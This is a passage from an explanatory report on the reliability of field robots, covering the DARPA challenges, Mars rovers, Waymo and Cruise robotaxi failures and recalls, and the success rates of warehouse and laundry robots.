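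| Hardware, power and radio | Flooded sensors, failed motor amplifiers, loose cables, flat batteries, lost signals | Spot the problem earlier and limit the damage, but not repair the part |

Software crashes do not fit neatly into this table because removing them requires better engineering rather than better judgement. A more intelligent planner cannot recover from a crash in the program that runs it, but programmers can fix the bug and a separate monitor can restart the program.

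Over the whole of Expo.02, a robot ran for an average of 3.3 hours between critical failures. By a rough calculation, eliminating software failures would have raised this to about 20 hours. If the robots had also coped with every visitor who pushed them, hardware failures would still have stopped each one about every 76 hours, or roughly once a week at the exhibition's opening hours. Completing 99% of eight-hour shifts without a failure would require an average of 800 hours between failures, more than ten times as long.

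The phone-packing run shows the same division in a modern fleet. Training raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, cutting failed attempts by more than 90%. The 30 faults were counted separately, and a better packing policy probably could not have prevented any of them. By contrast, a better route planner could have prevented many of the interventions in the forest, though probably not the one in the bog.

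Robots often have trouble recovering when they get stuck. When the STRANDS robots could not find a path, they waited and tried again, backed up the way they had come, or requested help. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel, and 42% of 1,700 attempts met that standard. Robots stuck on carpet commanded a higher speed from their motors, which worked in only 16 of 263 attempts. A robot with better judgement might learn to avoid that carpet, but only if its task did not require crossing it.

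### Why the failure rates are hard to compare

The STRANDS results also show how much a robot's measured reliability depends on the definition of failure. Hawes and colleagues let a run continue unless the system failed beyond recovery or needed expert help that it had not requested. By that standard, the 2015 runs lasted an average of about 214 hours, including charging time. During the same period, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, or one every 39 minutes. In some of these attempts, they asked a passer-by for a push. The Expo.02 team was also lenient, and did not count a failure when staff had to move a robot that had stopped because it was too close to an object.

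Many failures also leave no usable record. Developers usually log data for one purpose and in their own format, according to *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes a robotic "black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, with its own power supply and a common format for data from different machines. Without something similar, investigators often have to rely on whatever the operator wrote down.

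The older figures are also too dated to be a good guide to which component will fail first on a new robot. Carlson and Murphy's robots date from the early 2000s, and the forest researchers consider today's legged machines mature enough to handle mud, branches and grass. However, computers, cables and networks still cause trouble in 2026, even on robots with far better software.

Finally, an hour of easy work counts the same as an hour of hard work. In the survey by Wienke and Wrede, developers' estimates of the mean time between failures fell into two clusters, one from minutes to a few hours and the other from days to weeks. Some respondents may have included time when their robots were idle. The forest missions also varied. In an English wood with summer undergrowth, the safety operator intervened every 97 seconds on average. On the last three missions in Switzerland, there was one intervention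 in 22 minutes, but the team had picked a plot with less undergrowth because the robot could not get through much of the forest.

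## What happened in the best-documented robot failures?

Individual cases show how a small problem turns into a lost robot, which average failure rates do not. Some of the fullest accounts come from NASA's Mars missions and from two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The severity of each failure depended largely on whether the designers had foreseen the conditions, whether the robot detected the problem, and whether a person could reach the robot.

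### Robots that nobody could reach

Operators had to abandon a rescue robot called Quince inside a reactor building at Japan's damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Parasuraman (2015), in *Few common failure cases in mobile robots*, cites this as a case of lost communication. A robot that has lost contact may still have working motors and a charged battery, but people can't safely go in to retrieve it where radiation is high.

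Many of Parasuraman's other examples come from inspection robots at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In CERN's tunnels, large metal objects reflect radio signals, and robots often lost their connection. Radiation can also damage electronics, either suddenly or as the dose builds up. Parasuraman recommends duplicating the most important components, estimating before each mission how far the battery and radio link will reach, and having the robot warn its operator before either gives out. Designers also have to decide in advance what the robot should do if it loses contact with its operator.

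Nobody can repair a robot on Mars, and instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. NASA planned for its Spirit rover to work for 90 Martian days, or sols. NASA JPL's *Computer Reconstruction of Spirit's Predicament* (2009) shows the rover sunk in soft ground on sol 1,900. One of its front wheels had already failed, so Spirit was driving backwards and dragging that wheel. In April 2009, its other wheels broke through a dark crust into soft, slippery sand. Spirit sank deeper as it tried to drive out, so engineers stopped it. They spent months rehearsing an escape with two test rovers, but Spirit never got free. In January 2010, NASA declared Spirit a "stationary research platform", according to the agency's *Mission News* (2010) page.

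The Ingenuity helicopter estimated its movement by tracking visible features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, Ingenuity flew over steep sand ripples with few features to track. Without accurate navigation, it landed badly, damaged its rotor blades and never flew again.

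The investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, but Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said the most likely of several possible root causes was "visually bland terrain," possibly combined with steep slopes, SpaceNews reported. The navigation system had already had trouble over similar ground on Flight 70, four weeks earlier, according to NASA JPL (2024). A helicopter that loses track of its position in flight still has to land, because it cannot stop and wait for instructions as a rover can.

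Spirit had worked for about 21 times its intended life when it got stuck. NASA planned up to five Ingenuity flights over 30 days, but the helicopter flew for almost three years. These records show that hardware can survive for years without repair, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy, because engineers on Earth studied the terrain and chose where the machines went. NASA probably set cautious original targets, since a space agency wants a mission to meet its minimum goals.

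### The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015

At the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015, people were allowed to pick up robots that fell, and often had to. Each team had an hour to complete eight tasks modelled on disaster response. The robot had to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, do a surprise task, cross debris or rough ground, and climb stairs. Robots carried their own power, and DARPA restricted communications for much of the run.

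Of the 23 teams that competed, 19 scored points and 10 earned more than half of those available, according to Robohub. In the 2013 trials, only three of 16 teams had earned more than half, even though their robots had external power and constant communications. Progress was fast, but DARPA had made the course easier than it first proposed. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* points out that teams could load their robots into the car before the clock started, and that there was no rubble between the car and the door.

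Videos of robots falling at the DARPA Robotics Challenge drew more than a million views within a month. To find out why the robots fell, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports and reviewed the footage for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found no robot that fell because its team had made it move too fast, which had been one theory, but time pressure did affect the operators. All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

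In the German team NimbRo's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the robot also became tangled in a piece of debris. Freeing it took a long time because the crew had never practised doing so, and the robot's actuators overheated in the meantime, which made the job harder. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), the team's own account, says that the operator interface was not designed to block dangerous commands and suggests that robots should pause automatically when something unexpected happens.

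The designers had foreseen the tasks, and many teams had practised on replicas of the course, but small differences still caused failures. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the ground level by four centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. The robot from IHMC, a Florida research institute, fell on the stairs partly because of a software bug that extensive testing had missed. Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU, used an Atlas humanoid that ran for hours, or at most days, between hardware failures. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, so the team regretted planning to use the drill with both hands.

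In another avoidable accident, CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University, crashed the car it was driving, apparently because it lost contact with its operators. Atkeson and colleagues note that the team could have programmed CHIMP to stop by itself if the link failed.

WPI-CMU avoided falls by detecting errors early. Its software continuously estimated the robot's "capture point", roughly the spot where it would have to put its foot to stop without falling, and corrected the estimate for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back against the robot's hand. If the point moved too far from the safe area under the feet, the robot froze and gave the operator time to step in. During the drill task, the robot nearly pushed itself over, but it stopped in time and the operator moved it back to safety. The team got through both days without a fall or a physical rescue, but it was slow, and its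 first run finished only about 30 seconds inside the time limit.

Few other robots could have managed without people nearby. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. CHIMP, which moved on tracks, got up after a fall, and Ackerman wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a disaster robot should be able to do this. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have been useful, or might even have survived, without physical help. Atkeson and both teams had ties to Carnegie Mellon, but the test is fairly objective because it depends on whether anyone had to touch the robot. Atkeson and colleagues also wrote that none of the robots could have dealt with a site like Fukushima Daiichi.

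Software has since taken over much of what the operators did. In 2015, IHMC's second-place robot needed an hour of close teleoperation to do the eight tasks. By 2026, the institute's Alex humanoid could go through doors and sort objects at several stations automatically, in tens of seconds and with little operator attention, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). Operators therefore have fewer chances to press the wrong button, although doors and sorting stations are a narrower test than the 2015 course.

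### Underground with one supervisor

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge limited human help more strictly, allowing only one person per team to command the robots. In the September 2021 final, teams sent robots into a Kentucky cavern fitted out with tunnels, caves and a mock subway station. They had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and phones, and report each one's position to within five metres.

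*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 tied on score, and that CERBERUS took the $2 million prize because it had reported its last object earlier.

| Team | Objects found | Trouble with ground robots in the final run |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | One of four walking robots was trapped for the rest of the run |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | Both walking robots fell, and one of two tracked robots lost a track |
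| MARBLE | 18 | One of two walking robots slipped on rock and fell |
| Explorer | 17 | One robot fell about 20 feet off a cliff |
| CoSTAR | 13 | Locomotion hardware failures disrupted the team's deployment |

At least five of the 12 main ground robots sent in by the top three teams had fallen or were stuck by the end of the hour. The other three teams in the final found 11 objects between them.

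**Lost radio links.** CERBERUS's trapped robot, a four-legged ANYmal, was walking to a new area when a moving obstacle blocked its route. DARPA had added such obstacles after the practice runs. A monitoring program detected no progress and ordered the robot to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that path too. Only the supervisor could cancel the order, but the robot was out of radio range and the supervisor did not realise it was still working. A second ANYmal got stuck in much the same way but was within radio range, so the supervisor freed it by sending it to explore elsewhere.

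The first robot detected that it was in trouble, but its software had only one response, which could not work. The failure came from a gap in the design rather than a limit of the technology. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), the MARBLE team's account, describes a robot that detected a trap door closing behind it. Its planner marked the route as blocked and continued with the updated map.

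Teams expected to lose contact underground and planned for it. CERBERUS let its robots explore out of range for 5 to 13 minutes at a time before they had to come back and report. Its robots also carried eight radio relays to drop along the way, but the supervisor was too busy to place more than three. CoSTAR's robots could pass data to each other. In a practice run described in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), one walking robot fell while out of contact, with 22 unsent messages about possible objects. Another robot walked up to it and brought back 10 of the messages. Of the five robots CoSTAR sent in that day, one fell and two got stuck, yet the team scored more points than any other.

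**Darkness, smoke and dust.** CERBERUS's lamps lit only about seven metres ahead, which was enough in a tunnel but not in a large cave. Smoke interfered with the cameras and could produce false laser readings. A long, blank white corridor gave the cameras almost nothing to track, much as the sand ripples had for Ingenuity. The ANYmals combined cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors to estimate their position, so they could fall back on the other sensors. Each robot's own map remained good, but the system that merged the maps at the base station relied mainly on camera images and performed badly in the corridor, so the supervisor mostly used the individual maps. When the team later reprocessed the images with a different method for picking out visual features, the merged map improved significantly.

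Robots can also cause poor visibility themselves. At a rehearsal in a Colorado mine in 2019, drones from team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB raised so much dust on take-off that it hindered all of the team's machines, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021).

*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that one of CSIRO's tracked robots got stuck on mine rails after 120 metres in an early round because it sat too low. The team later changed its robots, but its walking robots slipped on train tracks in both practice runs before the final. For the prize run, the supervisor steered them away from that part of the course. A CERBERUS robot also caught a foot in a rail during practice, and it drew so much current trying to push forward that it shut down.

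MARBLE's robot fell on rock that was slippery by design, where many people also fell after the event. It had no software to detect a fall or get itself upright, and it also lost track of its position. The team listed all three problems as things to fix.

Before the final, CERBERUS set its gas detector to report carbon dioxide at half the concentration DARPA had specified, hoping to detect leaks from farther away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to check them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. Reliable walking and navigation had freed the supervisor from steering, but because the threshold was poorly chosen, checking gas reports took up much of the time saved.

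Practice helped with many of these problems. CERBERUS logged 86 days of field tests in four countries and refused to install untested software improvements the night before the final. CoSTAR ran more than 150 field tests, but pandemic restrictions kept its members away from their laboratory and robots, and the team blamed its hardware failures on too little integration work. In one practice run, its robots explored successfully but recorded no objects because of a camera fault.

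### How quickly did walking improve?

Falling while walking is the clearest case of a field failure becoming less common. In 2019, results from a test of NASA's two-legged Valkyrie robot for bomb disposal were still much like those of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports that of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded, 10 ended in falls, and 4 ended with the robot in a stance it could not walk out of. Wrong force-sensor readings contributed to six failures. In four others, the robot stubbed its toe on a cinder block, partly because its feet followed paths fixed in advance.

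Four-legged robots were improving faster. In the first year of the Subterranean Challenge, only two of 11 teams relied mainly on legged robots on the ground, and both did poorly. Two years later, all the top six teams used four-legged robots. Over that period, CERBERUS more than doubled its robots' walking speed, from 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second, and none of its four ANYmals fell at the final event. They used a learned locomotion controller, which developers train to place the feet instead of programming each movement by hand. The controller also used terrain data, so the robots could adjust their steps before their feet touched the ground.

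Learned control was probably only part of the reason CERBERUS had no falls. The team had also switched to a stronger robot, limited its speed and used a cautious route planner that tended to go around high rails. The sample was also small, since the four ANYmals walked only about 1.7 kilometres in the prize run. CoSTAR's walking robots fell once in 1.4 kilometres during the practice run described above, and at that rate a team would have almost a 30% chance of covering 1.7 kilometres without a fall. The change in the teams' choice of robots is therefore stronger evidence than one team's perfect record.

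Learning worked better for some kinds of movement than for others. CSIRO trained a controller by trial and error to drive its wide tracked robots through narrow gaps. The controller succeeded 93% of the time in simulation but only 73% on the real robot. The team used a conventional planner instead, partly because they could not know what the course would look like. The final included tunnels far narrower than the team had expected, and the conventional planner handled them.

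Two-legged robots took longer to become dependable. At the final of the Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely operated robots, the only humanoids that did not fall were those with wheels instead of legs, according to *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023). The humanoids also needed people to get them going again after a loss of control. An operator watching through a robot's cameras has trouble noticing what is behind it, and one tipped a robot over by backing it into boulders.

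By contrast, the four-legged robots in the 2025 forest surveys mostly needed help with finding a route rather than with staying upright.

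## Why did driverless vehicles reach the public first, and how do they still fail?

Driverless cars reached the public before robots that cook or clean because moving through a space tolerates more error than handling objects, and because roads are unusually orderly. On city streets, Waymo's cars now crash far less often than human drivers. Driverless cars still fail when roads become disorderly, for example at roadworks, in floods and after a collision.

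### Why moving is easier than handling

Rivière and Denain rate navigation as the most mature ability they assessed. They note that it tolerates small position errors, that a moving robot has no contact forces to manage, and that navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. For a car, almost any contact other than its tyres on the road is a crash, while a kitchen robot has to touch things all day.

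Roads also change slowly enough for companies to map them in advance. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes how Waymo maps the streets of a new city and tests its cars there with specialist drivers at the wheel before it opens. Ordinary driving also produces useful data. A car with cameras can record what the driver saw and how they used the wheel and pedals, which are almost all the software needs to control. Nobody keeps comparable records of people doing household tasks such as fetching cups.

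A car that is unsure what to do can usually slow down or stop, but if a robot stops halfway through pouring tea, the tea keeps flowing. Stopping is much less safe in a fast lane, however, and it was impossible for the Ingenuity helicopter in flight.

### Delivery robots, underwater vehicles and mine trucks

Other kinds of vehicle support the case that navigation is easier. According to Rivière and Denain, Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks that work continuously in remote mines with minimal human oversight. Several companies sell underwater vehicles that inspect pipes and cables. Food delivery is still at the pilot stage, although Uber Eats has used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years. Delivery drones fly above most obstacles, and their operators report high reliability, but the wheeled robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle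 of the road.

The evidence on reliability is weaker than the evidence of use. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of underwater vehicles at "well above 99%", but they infer this from years of commercial use because they found no official figures. About 5% of dives by Sentry, the deep-sea survey vehicle, did not meet their main objectives. Sentry's dives are much longer than those of a small inspection vehicle with a two-hour battery, so both figures could be right. But customers might also keep using a machine that fails one time in 20 if the alternative is sending a diver.

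Navigation is also much harder on bad ground, where the forest robots kept needing help and the Spirit rover got permanently stuck. So the advantage is mainly for machines that roll on prepared surfaces, or that fly or swim through mostly empty space.

### From the desert race to paid rides

In October 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in DARPA's Grand Challenge. In the first race, 19 months earlier, no vehicle had covered even eight miles. In November 2007, six vehicles finished the Urban Challenge, which DARPA held in a mock city with moving traffic but no pedestrians.

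Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The first public service came 15 years after the desert race and 13 years after the city race.

Wide service took longer still. Waymo's first freeway rides came in November 2025 (James, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*, 2025). By September 2026, almost 19 years after the city race, the company was operating in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

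Once Waymo's service worked, it grew quickly. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and had passed half a million by November 2026, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But the four million miles a week Waymo reported in February 2026 were only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the United States.

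The length of the delay depends on which demonstration seems convincing. The DARPA races showed that a car could drive itself for hours on a closed course, but not that it could cope with cyclists, children or double-parked vans. A later starting point is October 2018, when California permitted Waymo to test on public roads with nobody at the wheel (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018). Waymo opened a public service in one city about two years after receiving that permit, and reached 14 cities after nearly eight.

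These dates are also for the most successful company, and most of its rivals are far behind. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six have received permits to test without one, and the paper describes Waymo as the only company with a permit for commercial deployment.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports on its safety data page that they had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, according to the same page.

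Waymo takes data on its own cars from the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

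Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human crash rate upward, because drivers do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment has a modest effect. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Most kinds of injury crash almost disappeared, but rear-end crashes fell by only about half:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
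|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's total. The published totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo hit another car from those in which another car hit it. Better software can prevent the first kind much more easily than the second.

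Waymo made this comparison itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

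The close agreement on injuries makes Waymo's figure more credible, though both studies depend on the company's own crash reports and mileage. IIHS also found large differences between cities. In Phoenix, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers', but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

These results apply to a limited set of driving conditions. The cars in Waymo's data drove only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo acknowledges that its data include little or no driving in snow and too few miles to compare death rates.

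### Closed lanes, school buses and floods

Several of Waymo's most serious recent failures caused no collision, so they do not appear in its crash statistics. In May 2026, the company paused freeway rides because of problems with construction zones. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that could drive past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

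The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California.

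One of two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November concerned closed freeway lanes. The recall documents list 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The recall applied to 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo had no remedy except to keep its cars off freeways. The company had responded to a flood-related recall earlier in 2026 with a similar restriction. Such restrictions reduce the danger quickly but don't make the cars better at handling the situations they now avoid.

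The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember an instruction to wait even if a bus then hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

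A quick update doesn't always solve the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Federal investigators are separately examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

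Most of these failures probably had little to do with position errors. A car can locate itself to the centimetre and still fail to recognise that a row of cones has closed the lane, or that an officer's hand signal overrides a green light. Good maps are least useful in these situations because someone has temporarily changed the rules of the road.

It is hard to know whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do, because nobody seems to count how often humans do it. But the cars' errors can be more closely linked than those of human drivers, because every car runs much the same software. That may be why three of them drove into one closure on the same day. The DMV was also worried about the construction workers in those zones. The 11 incidents were harmless, but that does little to reassure those workers.

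### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The best-known failure of a driverless taxi began on 2 October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it.

The car stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is a reasonable response to one. The car therefore moved towards the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

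The second part of the accident was a failure of state estimation. The planner chose a response that would have been sensible for a different kind of crash, and the motors carried it out correctly. A safety test that ended at the first impact would have missed the problem. A human driver could have got out and looked under the car, but the Cruise car had nobody on board.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, citing among its reasons that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. The Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

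### How often do the cars need remote help?

When a driverless car reaches a situation it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry, but the car's software still does the driving. Each answer counts as an intervention, but Waymo argues that the cars are still autonomous. It describes the help as extra context for "certain challenging or uncommon situations" and cites an outside audit that found its programme in line with industry best practice.

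Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help, but its staffing sets an upper limit. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, which adds up to roughly 11,800 hours of work a week. The cars drive four million miles a week, so there is one hour of an assistant's time for every 340 miles. If each request took a minute, the cars could request help at most once every six miles on average. The real rate must be lower, because the assistants cannot be busy every minute.

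Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were on the road at once, its 70 assistants could help at most 2.3% of them at a time. This suggests that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did, but the comparison is rough because Waymo does not say how many of its cars are usually on the road.

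Peak demand for help also matters more than the average. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for an assistant to confirm this first. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Staffing that is adequate on an ordinary day can therefore be far too low in an emergency, when other road users most need the cars to get out of the way.

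California has since changed its rules to deal with some of these problems. Emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, and remote staff must meet new standards, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. An electronic boundary around the zone gives the car information that a human driver would get from seeing a fire engine across the road, and it makes the street slightly more structured.

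### Is driving a fair precedent for other robots?

Other robots could reach the public faster than driverless cars did because their mistakes usually do less harm. A car that makes a bad decision at 40 miles per hour can kill someone, while a laundry robot may do nothing worse than fold a shirt badly. The mine trucks support this argument. They are heavy and dangerous, but mining companies can keep most people out of their way, and Rivière and Denain count them among the most mature autonomous machines outside factories.

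Driverless cars also need permits that a laundry robot does not. In California, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Passenger services need separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CBS News reported that the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025, but that the company still needed the CPUC's permission to open in San Diego. The commission approved a Waymo application on 14 August 2026, according to a CPUC (2026) letter, and Waymo's San Diego service opened to the public less than three weeks later.

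But regulation probably explains only months of the delay. Waymo's whole fleet covers the required minimum of 50,000 miles in about two hours. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so meeting the minimum proves little about safety. Arizona regulated driverless cars much more lightly than California did, yet Phoenix got its public service only two years before San Francisco. Developers spent most of the 13 years after the city race making the cars work.

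Driverless cars had advantages that many other robots lack. Developers could collect data from millions of miles of human driving, and every car had the same basic task of following a route without hitting anything. Roads have standard signs, and other drivers mostly obey the same rules. A household robot has to work in unmapped rooms with thousands of kinds of objects, many of which it must touch, so it could take longer than a car to become dependable.

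But today's robot developers start with much better technology. The teams in the 2005 desert race had no neural networks that could reliably recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, and developers spent part of the next decade on problems that a new company can now solve with existing software. The 13 years between the city race and the first public service are therefore a poor estimate of how long another kind of robot will take.

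The order in which driverless cars improved is a better guide. Developers first made ordinary driving work, then opened a service in a small area with remote help, and they are still working on rare situations after 271 million miles. A laundry robot could earn money without completing that last stage, because its rare failures do little harm. A robot that lifts frail people out of bed would need to complete it first, and its developers would have far less data to learn from than Waymo had.

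## How dependable are robots that handle objects in warehouses, factories and shops?

The best warehouse and factory robots now succeed in more than 99% of attempts to pick, place or fold something. In most of these jobs, people make the work easier by staying out of the robot's way, giving it one kind of item, or standing by to help. Success rates drop when the objects vary or the job combines several skills, and companies seldom publish how often staff step in.

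### Which handling tasks can robots do?

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated 11 handling tasks for Epoch AI. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whether or not it was humanoid. They considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places, and then put the task at one of five levels:

| Level | What robots have done | Industrial tasks | Household tasks |
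|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
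| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | None | None |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied items | None |

Picking and placing reached the top level because warehouses are stable, their owners can design them around the robot, and the task is simple. Amazon's Vulcan arm adjusts its grip for items ranging from books to bags of Skittles and works at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, appears to unload boxes faster than people. From interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These rates have not been measured, and the difference matters because a robot at 99% would need help ten times as often as one at 99.9%.

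The cable task is to connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer, which must then start normally. No robot had attempted it, but several had done easier versions. One inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds each time. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This is harder than inserting rigid connectors because the cables are flexible, so they twist and sag. But all these sockets were easy to reach, while the inside of a computer case is cramped and hard to see into. A factory that can redesign its product so that the sockets are easy to reach may not need to wait for robots that can work in cramped spaces.

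Cleaning a kitchen got the same rating for a different reason. It combines three jobs: loading the dishwasher, cleaning and putting away other items, and wiping the surfaces. A robot made by the US company Figure loaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash, about 40% more slowly than a person, but it did not handle cutlery. Other robots wiped counters and cleaned a greasy pan. Rivière and Denain thought some of these jobs were individually close to "validated in lab", but no robot had done all three. If a robot succeeded at each job 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would clean the whole kitchen only 73% of the time. Nobody had tested how robots handle dried food or a nearly full dishwasher.

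### Uniform work in laundries and factories

Robots are better at folding when the items are all alike. DYNA Robotics' robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, which implies about five bad folds. According to Rivière and Denain, it worked at roughly 60% of human speed. That seems inconsistent with the total. The robot averaged one napkin every 102 seconds, so a person would need about a minute for each, and few people take that long. Perhaps the fold was elaborate, or the speed figure excludes pauses.

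DYNA's robot also folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months at a business called Monster Laundry, and 99% of them passed a quality check. That leaves about 2,000 rejected towels, or 22 a day, which a laundry can easily refold. However, the check covered only finished towels, so it does not show how often staff had to untangle a towel or restart the robot.

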